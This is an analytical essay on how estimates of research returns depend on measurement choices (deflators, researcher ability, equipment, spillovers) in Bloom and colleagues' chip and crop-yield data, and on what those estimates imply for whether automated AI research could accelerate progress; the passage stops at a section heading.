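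The lab equipment model also shows how much β and r depend on the unit used to measure effort. If effort is measured in researchers, the model economy has β = 0, because a fixed number of researchers sustains growth. If effort is measured in constant dollars, the same economy has β = 1 and r = 1, because technology and spending both grow by 2% a year. This is the borderline case of the AI feedback loop, in which better technology raises research spending in proportion and growth neither speeds up nor slows down. An estimate of r is therefore incomplete without the method used to convert money into effort.

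The justification for dividing research spending by a wage is weaker for chips than the algebra suggests. Bloom and colleagues extend the argument to many products with a model by Peter Howitt, in which the quality of each product rises in step with wages. Chip density has risen far faster than any wage, so w/A is not constant for chips. The remaining argument is intuitive: dividing spending by a wage gives a number of people, and the fully endogenous theory requires a constant number of people to produce constant percentage growth. Given an 18-fold rise in effort, this is enough to reject that theory for chips, but it is a weaker basis for deciding whether r is 4, 5 or 6.

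### The wage series and consumer prices

The wage in the denominator is the mean personal income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. Before 1991, the series covers men with four or more years of college. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they repeated all their calculations with GDP per person instead, which the model also permits because GDP per person rises with A.

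They apply the American wage series to companies all over the world, including Samsung and Toshiba. If engineers in Asia earn less than American graduates, a dollar spent there buys more research than the series implies. As the industry moved towards Asia, research effort would then have risen more than the measure shows. A faster rise in Asian wages would partly offset this error.

In 2020, the blog Nintil tested how much the choice of deflator matters, using a narrower group of companies made up of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the firms that supply chip-making equipment. Their combined research spending rose nearly 16-fold between 1995 and 2015. The income series rose from $48,450 to $92,898, a factor of 1.92, so deflating by it gives an 8.11-fold rise in the effective number of researchers. With consumer prices as the deflator, Nintil got 8.33, but it mistakenly divided by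 1.8. Cumulative inflation was 55.5%, so the divisor should have been 1.555, which gives about a tenfold increase.

The correction barely changes r. If density kept growing by 35% a year, an 8.11-fold rise in effort over 20 years gives an r of 3.3, and a tenfold rise gives 3.0. Both values are well below 5, because research effort at these companies grew much faster than in the baseline series. Nintil treats its factor of about eight as matching a low estimate by Bloom and colleagues, but their estimate covers 43 years and Nintil's covers only 20.

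Nintil is right that no reasonable deflator makes research productivity constant in this industry. However, the calculation with consumer prices doesn't independently support this conclusion, because a constant-dollar measure shows a decline even in a fully endogenous economy, as argued above. The gap between 8.11 and 10 is the growth of graduates' real pay, about 1% a year. If real pay grew at that rate from 1971 to 2014, switching to consumer prices would lower the baseline r from about 5.1 to 4.5.

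### Less able researchers

A more serious problem with the wage series is that the mix of people who graduate from college changed between 1971 and 2014. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so average pay would rise more slowly than pay for a fixed level of talent. Dividing research spending by average pay would then overstate the growth of research effort and understate r. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is one reason they also run a check using GDP per person.

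They also argue that their method already accounts for falling talent among researchers. If companies hire the best people first, later recruits are weaker and earn less, so research spending rises by less than the headcount does. This is their main reason for setting λ to 1.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, show that dividing research spending by the average wage removes the adjustment for ability that spending already contains. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each earn $100,000, and then hires another 100 who are half as able and each earn $50,000. Spending rises from $10 million to $15 million, which correctly reflects a 50% increase in total ability. But the average wage falls to $75,000, and dividing $15 million by $75,000 gives 200, which is just the headcount. The correct divisor is the pay for a fixed amount of ability, $100,000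 in this case, which can't be calculated from average pay without knowing how average ability has changed.

Bloom and colleagues divide by the pay of all male graduates, so the cancellation is exact only if ability fell equally among researchers and other graduates. But Ekerdt and Wu attribute the fall mainly to the expansion of college education, which affects both groups. Their headcount of researchers since 1960 also rises much like the effective number of researchers, as one would expect if dividing by the wage adjusts little for ability.

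To estimate the fall, they define researchers as scientists and engineers whose main activity at work is research or development. The number of such people in the United States rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. In the model that Ekerdt and Wu fit to the data, people differ in ability and choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research, according to the pay and other rewards they expect. Two features of the data pin down the result:

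- Researchers who left for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of research are less able than the average researcher.
- Pay became more unequal among researchers and among other graduates, as one would expect if colleges admitted people from further down the range of ability.

In the 2024 version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. In the 2026 version, they estimate a fall of 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. According to the latest abstract, after adjusting for ability, research productivity has declined half as much as earlier work suggested.

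For the whole economy, Ekerdt and Wu's count of researchers gives a β of 1.8, or an r of 0.56, before adjusting for ability. Their adjustment multiplies predicted long-run growth by 1.85. Long-run growth is proportional to r in these models, so r rises to about 1. The same adjustment raises the lower r of 0.32 in Bloom and colleagues' published estimates to 0.6.

A decline in researchers' ability matters less for chips, where research effort grew much faster. If the ability of chip researchers also fell by about 1.2% a year, effort rose about 11-fold instead of 18-fold, and r is a little over 6 instead of 5.

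Ekerdt and Wu call this kind of diminishing returns transitional because it depends on the share of the workforce that does research. Once that share stops rising, a growing population supplies new researchers as able as the existing ones. By contrast, a λ below 1 reduces the returns to adding researchers even when their share of the workforce is constant.

The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends on treating pay as a measure of ability. The estimate is most sensitive to the rise in pay inequality among graduates. Ekerdt and Wu rule out an ageing workforce as the cause of this rise, since inequality rose by a similar amount among researchers under 35. But if employers came to pay more for the same difference in talent, inequality would also rise, and the model would wrongly show a fall in average ability. The data on people changing jobs are a more direct test, but they cover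 only 2010 to 2015, so the model has to extrapolate back to 1960.

Other evidence at least supports the direction. Ekerdt and Wu compare aptitude test scores from two long-running surveys of young Americans, begun in 1979 and 1997. Scores were lower and more spread out among scientists and engineers in the later group, but not among other workers. They also find that inventors who first obtained a patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of each patent. They caution that later inventors may have gained less from experience, perhaps because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute.

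The check with GDP per person only partly answers this criticism. It avoids the problem of the changing quality of graduates, but it assumes that pay for a given level of ability grew in line with GDP per person. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, pay grew faster than that because the returns to skilled work rose, which also drew more people into college.

### Research capital as a separate input

The lab equipment model assumes that equipment becomes more affordable for every researcher as wages rise. Growiec and colleagues instead measure equipment directly. They calculate a stock of research capital from past investment, subtracting 15% each year for wear and obsolescence. Once they account for equipment, they find no long decline in research productivity.

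Their own growth rates for 1968 to 2019 suggest that the equipment is not the main reason for this result. Capital grew by 3.4% a year and labour by 2.1%. If capital has a weight of one third, the value they assume in most of their estimates, the two combine to growth of about 2.5% a year. Research spending divided by a wage grew by 2.45% a year over the same period, so for the American economy the wage method gives almost the same growth in effort as counting equipment separately.

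The choice of output makes a larger difference. Growiec and colleagues use new patent applications, which grew by 3.2% a year, faster than the inputs. Bloom and colleagues would divide new patents by the existing stock to get a percentage improvement, and by that definition research productivity fell by 1.6% a year in the same patent data. The stock of patents in force grew by 2.4% a year, so the growth-rate ratio gives an r of almost exactly 1, compared with about 0.3 when TFP is the output.

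Equipment grew faster than labour, so the shortage of equipment also appears only after adjusting for changes in the productivity of each input. Growiec and colleagues estimate that research labour became 1.1% more productive each year, while research capital became 1.3% to 1.6% less productive on average, with large swings. With these adjustments, effective labour grew by about 3.2% a year and effective capital by only about 2%. The productivity trends come from fitting the model to the data, not from separate observations.

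The finding that equipment and researchers are poor substitutes is harder to dismiss, and it matters more in a field where equipment prices move very differently from wages. For example, a hypothetical laboratory divides its budget equally between researchers and equipment. Over ten years, wages rise by half, the price of equipment halves, and consumer prices rise by 20%.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Increase |
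|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $10 million | $30 million | 3-fold |
| Wage | $100,000 | $150,000 | 1.5-fold |
| Price of a unit of equipment | $100,000 | $50,000 | 0.5-fold |
| Researchers employed | 50 | 100 | 2-fold |
| Units of equipment bought | 50 | 300 | 6-fold |

Suppose the technology improves eightfold over the decade, or three doublings. The estimate of r then depends on the deflator:

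| Deflator | Increase in research effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 2-fold | 3.0 |
| Consumer prices | 2.5-fold | 2.3 |
| Separate prices for researchers and equipment, equally weighted | 3.5-fold | 1.7 |

The wage method attributes to the researchers everything that the cheap equipment made possible. That is acceptable in the lab equipment model, where the price of equipment falls relative to wages only as fast as general productivity grows, perhaps 1% or 2% a year. In this laboratory it falls by about 11% a year. This can happen when research depends on computing, so AI research budgets need their own deflator.

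If the laboratory doubles its researchers again but cannot buy more equipment, an r of 3 would wrongly imply another eightfold improvement in the long run. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling the researchers alone raises effort by only 41%, and an r of 1.7 then gives an improvement of about 1.8-fold. If researchers are as poor a substitute for equipment as Growiec and colleagues estimate, the improvement would be even smaller.

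## Which research counts towards Moore's law

The estimated 18-fold rise in research effort on chips depends on which companies are included, in this case 41, and how much of each company's budget is counted. Intel also writes software and Samsung also makes televisions, so not all of their spending goes towards chips. Research outside these companies matters too, and a discovery in a university chemistry department may increase transistor density more than either company's latest project. Bloom and colleagues recalculated the rise using several definitions of relevant research. The choice of definition changes the estimate of r more than the choice of deflator does.

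### Narrow and broad measures

The companies do not publish their spending on Moore's law, so Bloom and colleagues infer it from patents. Under the narrow measure, they multiply each firm's research budget by the share of its patents in H01L, the international patent class for semiconductor devices, using a moving average. Intel's share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010.

The broad measure counts all the research of specialists such as Intel and National Semiconductor, but only a share of the research of conglomerates such as IBM, RCA and Toshiba, based on their patents. In some versions, Bloom and colleagues also halve the weight of the conglomerates and of newer firms such as the memory-chip maker Micron, because even their semiconductor patents may have little to do with Moore's law.

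Density growth is 35% a year in all these calculations, so only the research series changes r.

| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Average fall per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, conglomerates and newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad, conglomerates and newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
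| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The baseline appears to be the broad measure with every firm at full weight. Halving the conglomerates' weight raises this figure from 18 to 26, and raises the narrow figure by about the same proportion, from 8 to 11. Counting less of their research makes the increase larger because they did much of the early work. For the change in weights to have this effect, they must have done more than half of the research in the narrow measure in 1971, even if their share had fallen to nothing by 2014.

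Neither measure is clearly better. The broad one counts all of Intel's research, including research on products that have nothing to do with density, and Intel's range of products has widened. It therefore probably overstates the growth of effort and understates r. The narrow one is accurate only if a dollar of research produces as many patents in one field as in another. Suppose that research on making chips costs three times as much per patent as Intel's other research. Then, while chips' share of patents fell from 75% to 8%, a factor of nine, their share of spending would have fallen from 90% to 21%, a factor of about four. The narrow measure would understate the growth of Intel's chip research by more than half.

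The patent class is also an imperfect match for the technology. For most of this period, it included light-emitting diodes (LEDs) and solar cells, which do not make processors denser. It excluded much of the work on processor design and design software, which is needed to make use of billions of transistors. On these measures, r for the industry as a whole is somewhere between 4.6 and 7.3, and there is no strong reason in the data to prefer either end of that range.

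### Why Intel alone gives 347

Intel was three years old in 1971, and its research was 0.4% of the industry total that Bloom and colleagues estimate for that year. Its counted research then grew by 13.6% a year. The narrow total for the industry grew by 4.8% a year, so the remaining 8.8 percentage points come from Intel's rising share of that total. A company can gain share for many reasons, so Intel's rising share is not evidence that transistors have become harder to shrink.

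The calculation also compares Intel's budget with density growth that the whole industry produced. In 1971, Intel was building on methods from older laboratories, including Fairchild, where its founders had worked. Intel's accounts contain none of that earlier spending. By 2014, Intel was paying for far more of the research behind its own chips, so counting only Intel's spending makes research productivity appear to collapse.

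Adding AMD barely changes the result, because AMD was just as young. Choosing these two firms because they later dominated the processor market guarantees a steep rise in research. Nintil's figures for TSMC and its suppliers imply an r of 3.3, but the same kind of selection probably lowers this estimate, since TSMC was only eight years old when that series began in 1995.

Bloom and colleagues recognise that if a series misses research in the early years and captures it later, effort appears to grow faster than it did. They therefore included firms that have since disappeared or faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. The 347-fold figure is best read as a measure of how large this error can become, and forecasters should not treat its r of 2.6 as a lower bound for the industry.

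### Research outside the boundary

Even the broad measure leaves out research by universities, government laboratories and companies in other industries, which can improve chips through spillovers. Bloom and colleagues argue that these spillovers cannot undermine their result. If a discovery in another branch of materials science improves chips, density rises without any increase in counted research, so measured research productivity goes up. Since measured productivity went down, spillovers could only have made the decline look smaller than it was.

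This is right about the effect of a spillover in the year it arrives, but a decline is a comparison between two dates, and spillovers may have been more important at the earlier one. To see how much this matters, let C be counted research and O the outside research that contributes to chips, measured so that a unit of either contributes equally. Total effort is C + O, and σ is the outside share of it. Counted research is then a fraction 1 − σ of the total, so

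true rise in effort = 18 · (1 − σ in 1971) / (1 − σ in 2014)

The correction depends only on how the share of relevant research done by outsiders changed. If they did half of it in both years, the figure is still 18.

| Outside share in 1971 | Outside share in 2014 | True rise in effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 18-fold | 5.1 |
| 0% | 50% | 36-fold | 4.2 |
| 50% | 0% | 9-fold | 6.7 |
| 94% | 0% | about 1 (no rise) | no finite value |

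Only the 0%-to-50% case fits the claim that spillovers hid part of the decline. When the outside share falls, the baseline overstates the decline. But research productivity could have been constant only if outsiders did 94% of the relevant research in 1971 and none in 2014, which isn't credible for an industry that already included IBM and Texas Instruments. We can therefore be confident that research productivity fell. The size of r, which forecasts of accelerating progress depend on, is much less certain.

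The direction of the error in r follows from the growth rates. Total effort grows at a weighted average of the two rates, (1 − σ) · (growth of C) + σ · (growth of O). Leaving out O therefore gives

measured r / true r = 1 + σ · (growth of O − growth of C) / (growth of C)

The measured r is too high if outside research grew faster than counted research, and too low if it grew more slowly. For example, if outside research is 30% of the total and counted research grows by 6.8% a year, the true r would be 4.5 with outside growth of 10% a year and 5.8 with outside growth of 4.3%.

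The outside share would shrink whenever the relevant outside research grew by less than 6.8% a year, which would not be unusual. Bloom and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote but say that they know of no evidence for it. If the relevant outside research was half of the total in 1971 and grew by 4.3% a year, as research effort did in the whole US economy, its share would have fallen to about a quarter by 2014, and r would be 6.0.

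The evidence that Bloom and colleagues cite against shrinking spillovers covers only part of the period. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) found that spillovers between US firms were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, with an apparent increase during the boom of 1995–2004. The study leaves out the first decade and a half of the chip data, when a decline seems most likely because the military and the space programme had supported the early industry. Its finding is also for the average firm. Even if a dollar of outside research helps chipmakers as much as before, outside research becomes a smaller share of the total when chipmakers' own research budgets grow faster.

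Some evidence suggests that one source of spillovers has declined. Using a model calibrated to US firms, Dyevre (2023) estimates that falling public research can explain about a third of the slowdown in US TFP growth between 1950 and 2017. Bloom and colleagues list a decline in basic research as a possible reason for falling research productivity, which is hard to reconcile with treating spillovers as harmless. But some outside inputs to chips have surely grown faster than 6.8% a year, notably the computing power available to chip designers. The net direction of the error is therefore unclear.

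### Why the price of light was left out

Lighting has one of the longest records of any technology. According to Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, the economist William Nordhaus calculated that an open fire gives 0.00235 lumens (units of visible light) per watt and a whale-oil lamp 0.13. An electric filament bulb gave 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883, and a compact fluorescent bulb gave 68 in 1992. Efficiency rose 26-fold between those dates, or about 3% a year.

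Bloom and colleagues considered adding Nordhaus's price of light as a case in the 2020 version of their paper, but dropped it because they could not construct a data series for the relevant research. Fluorescent bulbs and LEDs made light cheaper, but so did better electric generators, and a list of lighting companies would miss some of this work. They had the same problem with the cost of sequencing a genome, which has fallen partly because computer chips improved.

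The choice of output determines how serious this problem is. If A is lumens per watt, research on generators is irrelevant and we could perhaps count the research of lamp manufacturers. If A is the amount of light that an hour's wages will buy, we also have to count research on power stations, transmission and fuel. Chips are easier partly because transistor density is a narrow measure of their performance. Computing power per dollar would be a more useful measure for most buyers, but it also depends on chip architecture, factory costs and software.

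Dropping such cases also means that the remaining case studies come from fields where a recognisable group of organisations pays for most of the research. Fields that borrow heavily from others are less likely to qualify, but their counted research might show constant or even rising productivity, because new methods keep arriving from outside. Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity is falling "everywhere we look", but their case studies are not a random sample of fields. The economy-wide figures do include lighting and everything that contributed to it, but one cannot tell from them whether research has become harder or is spread over more products.

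### Networks of fields

Instead of choosing one boundary, economists can model many fields and the links between them. Rachel Ngai and Roberto Samaniego took a step in this direction in *Accounting for Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries* (2011). Bloom and colleagues describe their model as semi-endogenous, with a separate idea production function for each industry. If research effort grows by 6% a year in every industry and λ = 1, an industry with a β of 0.2 improves by 30% a year and one with a β of 4 by 1.5%. Chips and the speed of aircraft can therefore both be on balanced growth paths, even though they have improved at very different rates.

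Links between fields add another term to the Jones equation. For chips that draw on optics, for instance, it becomes

growth rate of A(chips) = θ · A(chips)^(−β) · A(optics)^φ · I^λ

where φ measures how much better optics helps chip research. On a balanced growth path, the drag from β must cancel the push from chip research and from optics together:

β · (growth of chips) = λ · (growth of chip research) + φ · (growth of optics)

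If optics improves by 10% a year and φ is 0.2, it adds 2 percentage points to the 6.8 from chip research. With λ = 1, β is then 8.8/35, or 0.25, and r for chip research alone is 4.0 instead of 5.1. The growth-rate ratio gives the higher figure because it includes progress from optics in the returns to chip companies' own research.

The original spillover argument works much better in this equation. Knowledge of optics accumulates, so as long as φ is constant and optics keeps improving, this knowledge always makes chip research look more productive over time and hides part of the decline. The argument fails when outsiders contribute individual improvements to chips and their effort does not keep pace, as in the formula with σ. Real spillovers are presumably a mixture of the two, and growth rates alone are not enough to determine the proportions.

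In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Ernest Liu and Song Ma (2024) use patent citations to estimate the links between fields. If a fifth of the citations in one field's patents refer to another field, that link gets a weight of a fifth. From these links, they conclude that a planner who cares about long-run growth should favour the fields on which many others build when allocating research money. A study of one field at a time would miss the benefit to those other fields, because it appears in their output.

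*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the network approach to AI, with software and hardware among the fields in the network. It identifies two feedback loops: a technological one, in which progress in each field helps research in the others, and an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

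A simplified example with two fields shows how the technological loop can change the threshold for r. Suppose that the number of chips and of human researchers is fixed, and that AI research effort is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by hardware performance. Let f be the degree of automation in a field, so that 1% more AI research effort raises the field's total research effort by f%. In steady growth, each technology grows at r times the growth of its research effort:

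growth of software = r(software) · f(software) · (growth of software + growth of hardware)

growth of hardware = r(hardware) · f(hardware) · (growth of software + growth of hardware)

Adding the two equations and dividing by total growth shows that steady growth requires r(software) · f(software) + r(hardware) · f(hardware) = 1. Progress accelerates if the sum is greater than 1.

If software research is fully automated and has an r of 0.8, its progress would fade without help from hardware. Automating 5% of hardware research, with the baseline r of 5.1 for chips, adds 0.05 × 5.1, or about 0.26. The total of 1.06 is enough for acceleration. The total would be 1.17 with the narrow measure of chip research and 1.03 with the broad measure at half weights. With the misleading figure for Intel alone, it would be 0.93 and progress would fade. The choice of which research to count towards chip progress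 can therefore determine whether AI progress accelerates, even when the estimate for software stays the same.

The example may overstate how much hardware helps. It assumes that each doubling of transistor density doubles the work a chip can do for an AI researcher, and it leaves out the years needed to turn a new design into installed chips. But it also omits the economic loop, which would make hardware look more helpful. Growing revenue can increase chip research without any automation, as it has for decades.

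Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in the model, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. Both results depend on the calibrated links and returns, which are subject to the measurement problems of every field in the network.

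*Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, an earlier qualitative account from Forethought, draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden and considers three loops separately. It puts the chance that each alone could sustain acceleration at about 50% for software, about 65% for chip technology, and about 80% for chip production. These are judgements about partly overlapping mechanisms, so one cannot combine them as though they were independent.

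Estimating a network of fields takes much more data than estimating a single field. Each field requires its own output series, research series and deflator, and ten fields have 90 possible links. Forty years of smooth trends are barely enough to separate λ from β in one equation, so they cannot identify 90 values of φ. Using citations to fix the relative size of the links in advance reduces the problem, but a citation doesn't measure how much the earlier invention helped. Patents also contain little information about research that companies keep secret, which is a particular weakness for AI software.

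For software and hardware, we would need to know what share of chip research AI already does, how much computing that research uses, and how long a better design takes to reach data centres. Estimating the links between fields requires periods when one field's funding changed sharply for reasons unrelated to the others. For example, if a government suddenly cut funding for optics, and chip progress slowed several years later even though chip companies kept up their own research, the size of the slowdown would give an estimate of φ.

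## Crop yields and the inputs that raise them besides research

Between 1960 and 2015, American farmers roughly doubled their yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. Plant breeders supplied better seed, but farmers also changed how much fertiliser they applied and how densely they planted, and the weather changed too. To estimate r for crops, one therefore has to decide how much of the rise in yields to credit to research. Counts of transistors on a chip largely avoid this problem, since little besides research can raise them.

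### The four-crop study

Bloom and colleagues use the national average yield per planted acre as the technology level A. Weather makes yields jump from year to year, so they fit a smooth curve through the annual figures and take its average growth over the following five years. To measure research effort, they add up public and private US research spending and divide the total by the wage of graduates, as they do for chips.

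The seed-only measure covers research on cross-breeding and genetic modification, including work on insect resistance and nutrient uptake. The wider measure adds research on crop protection, mainly herbicides and pesticides. Both leave out research on machinery, farm management and the handling of crops after harvest. The table gives the results for 1969 to 2009, with λ = 1.

| Crop | Research counted | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | β | r = 1/β | Growth-rate ratio |
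|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Seed only | 23-fold | 52-fold fall | 7.1 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Corn | Wider | 5.3-fold | 12-fold fall | 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Soybeans | Seed only | 23-fold | 19-fold fall | 6.3 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Soybeans | Wider | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold fall | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Cotton | Seed only | 11-fold | 3.8-fold fall | 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Cotton | Wider | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold rise | −1.0 | none | 1.0 |
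| Wheat | Seed only | 6.1-fold | 12-fold fall | 6.8 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Wheat | Wider | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold fall | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The last three columns follow from figures that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculated with a faster-growing wage series. With that series, research productivity for corn seed falls by 8.9% a year and β is 6.4. Dividing 8.9 by 6.4 gives the growth of corn yields, 1.39% a year. With the usual wage series, research productivity falls by 9.9% a year on the seed-only measure and 6.2% on the wider one, so

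seed only: β = 9.9/1.39 ≈ 7.1, and r = 1/7.1 ≈ 0.14

wider: β = 6.2/1.39 ≈ 4.5, and r = 1/4.5 ≈ 0.22

The growth-rate ratio gives higher values for corn because it assumes that yields grew at a steady rate, when in fact their growth slowed. Research effort on corn seed rose 23-fold while research productivity fell 52-fold, so yield growth must have fallen by a factor of about 2.3. Longer records also show a slowdown. According to the agricultural economics magazine Choices, maize yields grew by 2.83% a year from 1950 to 1990 and by 1.45% a year from 1990 to 2008, while growth in wheat yields fell from 2.18% to 0.71% a year.

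Cotton yields, by contrast, were growing about 2.8 times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, while the wider measure of research rose by a factor of only 1.7, so cotton has the only negative β in the appendix.

The spending series behind this result is weak. There is no direct record of how companies divided their crop-protection research among crops, so Bloom and colleagues averaged three related measures, including each crop's share of pesticide sales. They knew how private seed research was divided among crops for only eight years between 1960 and 2001, and interpolated the rest. The result for cotton also depends heavily on yield growth at the two ends of the period. The growth-rate ratio, which uses only average growth, gives an r of 1.0.

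### What else raises yields

Berry and Schlenker (2011) found that a smooth, nearly linear time trend and a few weather variables explain American yields very well. They call the trend "technology", but it includes the effect of anything that changes steadily over time, such as the amount of fertiliser used on each field.

Weather can also distort the trend. Smoothing removes the effect of a single drought but not that of a decade of gradually better summers, which can make technological gains look too large. Worsening weather can make them look too small. In one study of irrigated wheat in Mexico's Yaqui Valley, technology raised yields by 103 kg per hectare a year, but rising temperatures offset nearly half of that gain, so raw yields rose by only 57 kg.

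A national average yield depends on which fields farmers plant. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, report that American wheat acreage fell by 48.5% between 1981 and 2019 while production fell by only 30.6%, so the yield per acre rose by 35%. Berry and Schlenker assume that newly planted land is two-thirds as productive as land already in use. If the same was true of the land that wheat farmers gave up, dropping it would have raised the average yield by 19% with no improvement in seed or methods. But if farmers gave their better wheat fields to more profitable crops, the switch would have lowered the average, and the yield figures would understate breeders' contribution.

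Irrigation raises yields directly in dry regions, and it also makes other inputs more worthwhile, since a farmer who does not fear drought can plant densely and fertilise heavily. Machinery mostly saves labour, though it can raise yields by letting farmers plant or harvest in a short spell of good weather. Because both research measures exclude mechanisation, any yield gain from machinery counts as a return to research on seeds and pesticides.

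Fertiliser and planting density are harder to separate from research because their effect depends on the seed. Modern corn hybrids tolerate crowding better than older ones. Suppose the yields, in bushels per acre, are as follows:

| | Sparse planting | Dense planting |
|---|---|---|
| Old hybrid | 100 | 95 |
| New hybrid | 105 | 130 |

A farmer who moves from the old hybrid and sparse planting to the new hybrid and dense planting gains 30 bushels. If the farmer changes the seed first, the new seed adds 5 bushels and the higher density then adds 25. If the farmer changes the density first, that lowers the yield by 5 bushels and the new seed then adds 35. The seed's share of the gain is 17% in the first order and 117% in the second, and neither order is more correct. Most of the gain comes from combining the two changes, so it can't be divided into separate contributions from seed and density.

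### A decomposition for Nebraska maize

Rizzo, Monzon and colleagues (2022), in *Climate and agronomy, not genetics, underpin recent maize yield gains*, nevertheless tried to divide the yield gains in irrigated maize (corn) among their causes. They used yields that farmers in three regions of Nebraska reported from about 3,000 fields a year between 2005 and 2018. Yields averaged 13.2 tonnes per hectare and rose by 186 kg per hectare a year.

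To isolate the effect of climate, they fed each year's weather into a computer model of maize growth while holding the hybrids and farming methods fixed. The simulated yield rose by 89 kg a year, mainly because cooler weather gave the grain longer to fill, so the crop collected more sunlight. They then surveyed 268 farmers about their methods around 2005 and around 2018, and multiplied each change by the effect on yield that earlier field studies had found. They attributed the rest of the yield gain to genetics.

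| Source of gain | Change, 2005 to 2018 | Yield gain (kg per hectare per year) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Longer grain filling, more CO₂ | 89 | 48% |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | 187 to 220 kg per hectare | 50 | 27% |
| Seeding rate | 7.4 to 8.0 seeds per square metre | 28 | 15% |
| Fungicide or insecticide | 27% to 61% of fields | 7 | 4% |
| Rotation with soybeans | 48% to 54% of fields | 2 | 1% |
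| Conservation tillage | 33% to 83% of fields | −13 | −7% |
| Genetics | Remainder | 24 | 13% |

The farming methods together account for 73 kg a year, or 39%. (The rows add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding.)

The 13% is the share due to genetics, not the share due to all research. Companies also developed the fungicides and insecticides through research, which Bloom and colleagues include in their wider measure. Rizzo and colleagues acknowledge that the gain from denser planting may be due to hybrids that tolerate it. Attributing that 28 kg gain to genetics instead of farming methods would raise the share due to genetics from 13% to 28%.

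The genetic gain is also calculated by subtracting the other contributions from the total, so it includes the errors in all of those estimates. If the crop model overstated the climate's contribution by a quarter, the genetic gain would nearly double. Rizzo and colleagues see no reason to expect a bias in either direction, but the genetic gain of 24 kg is much less certain than the total gain of 186 kg.

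Plant scientists more often estimate genetic progress by growing old and new hybrids side by side. Such trials in favourable conditions found gains of 0.60% to 0.83% a year, compared with the 0.17% estimated for Nebraska. Rizzo and colleagues argue that the trials are unfair to the old hybrids, which breeders selected for the soils, climate and farming methods of their own time. In two of the trials, the gain was much smaller, or zero, among hybrids from the last 20 years. The true rate for recent decades is probably between the two estimates. The Nebraska shares do not apply to the whole period from 1969 to 2009, because the Nebraska farmers were already getting 84% of the model's estimate of the possible yield and so had less room to improve than farmers had in 1969.

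TFP can instead be used as the technology level, since it already excludes the contribution of fertiliser, machinery, land and labour. For American agriculture between 1970 and 2007, the appendix by Bloom and colleagues implies a β of about 2.2, or an r of about 0.45, using American research. With global research from 1980 to 2010, r is about 0.3.

These values are higher than most of those for yields, even though TFP leaves out the gains from extra inputs. Saving labour raises TFP but not yield per acre. *The Drivers of U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth* estimates that farm output grew by 1.58% a year between 1910 and 2007, while all inputs combined grew by only 0.16% a year. Farmers used more fertiliser and machinery but much less labour. Extra inputs therefore explain about a tenth of the growth in total output, but they can explain a much larger part of the growth in yields.

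### Knowledge that builds up and decays

Alston and Pardey, two agricultural economists, accept that growth has fallen relative to research, but they deny that this shows researchers have become less productive. Using their own data for the whole US economy, they find that growth per unit of research fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, close to Bloom and colleagues' figure.

In the models that agricultural economists prefer, productivity depends on a stock of knowledge, K, which is a weighted sum of past research:

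K = w₀ · (research this year) + w₁ · (research last year) + w₂ · (research two years ago) + …

A = constant · K^κ

The weights start at zero, because a breeding programme takes years to produce a variety and farmers take more years to adopt it. They rise to a peak and then decline as pests adapt or better varieties replace the old ones. In the two most common versions, research stops contributing after 35 or 50 years.

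If research spending is constant, new knowledge eventually only replaces what is lost. The knowledge stock, K, then stops growing, and so does productivity. Growth per researcher falls to zero even though each researcher adds as much to K as before. Alston and Pardey therefore argue that dividing growth by the number of researchers does not show whether ideas are getting harder to find.

This is a strong objection to the phrase "harder to find" but a much weaker one to low estimates of r. Suppose we add decay at a constant rate δ to the Jones equation:

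growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ − δ

With constant effort, A now stops rising once the first term has fallen to δ, at a level proportional to I^(λ/β), or I^r. In the model with a knowledge stock, the final level is proportional to research effort raised to the power κ. So κ has the same role as r, including when research grows steadily.

In work with Shanchao Wang, Alston and Pardey estimate κ for American agriculture at 0.31 in their preferred version and between 0.21 and 0.30 with other patterns of weights. These regressions count only public research and attribute part of productivity growth to a separate time trend, so the estimates are not strictly comparable with the r of 0.3 to 0.45 from TFP. Still, the critics' preferred estimate implies that doubling research raises farm productivity by only about 24% in the long run.

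### Lags and the wheat data

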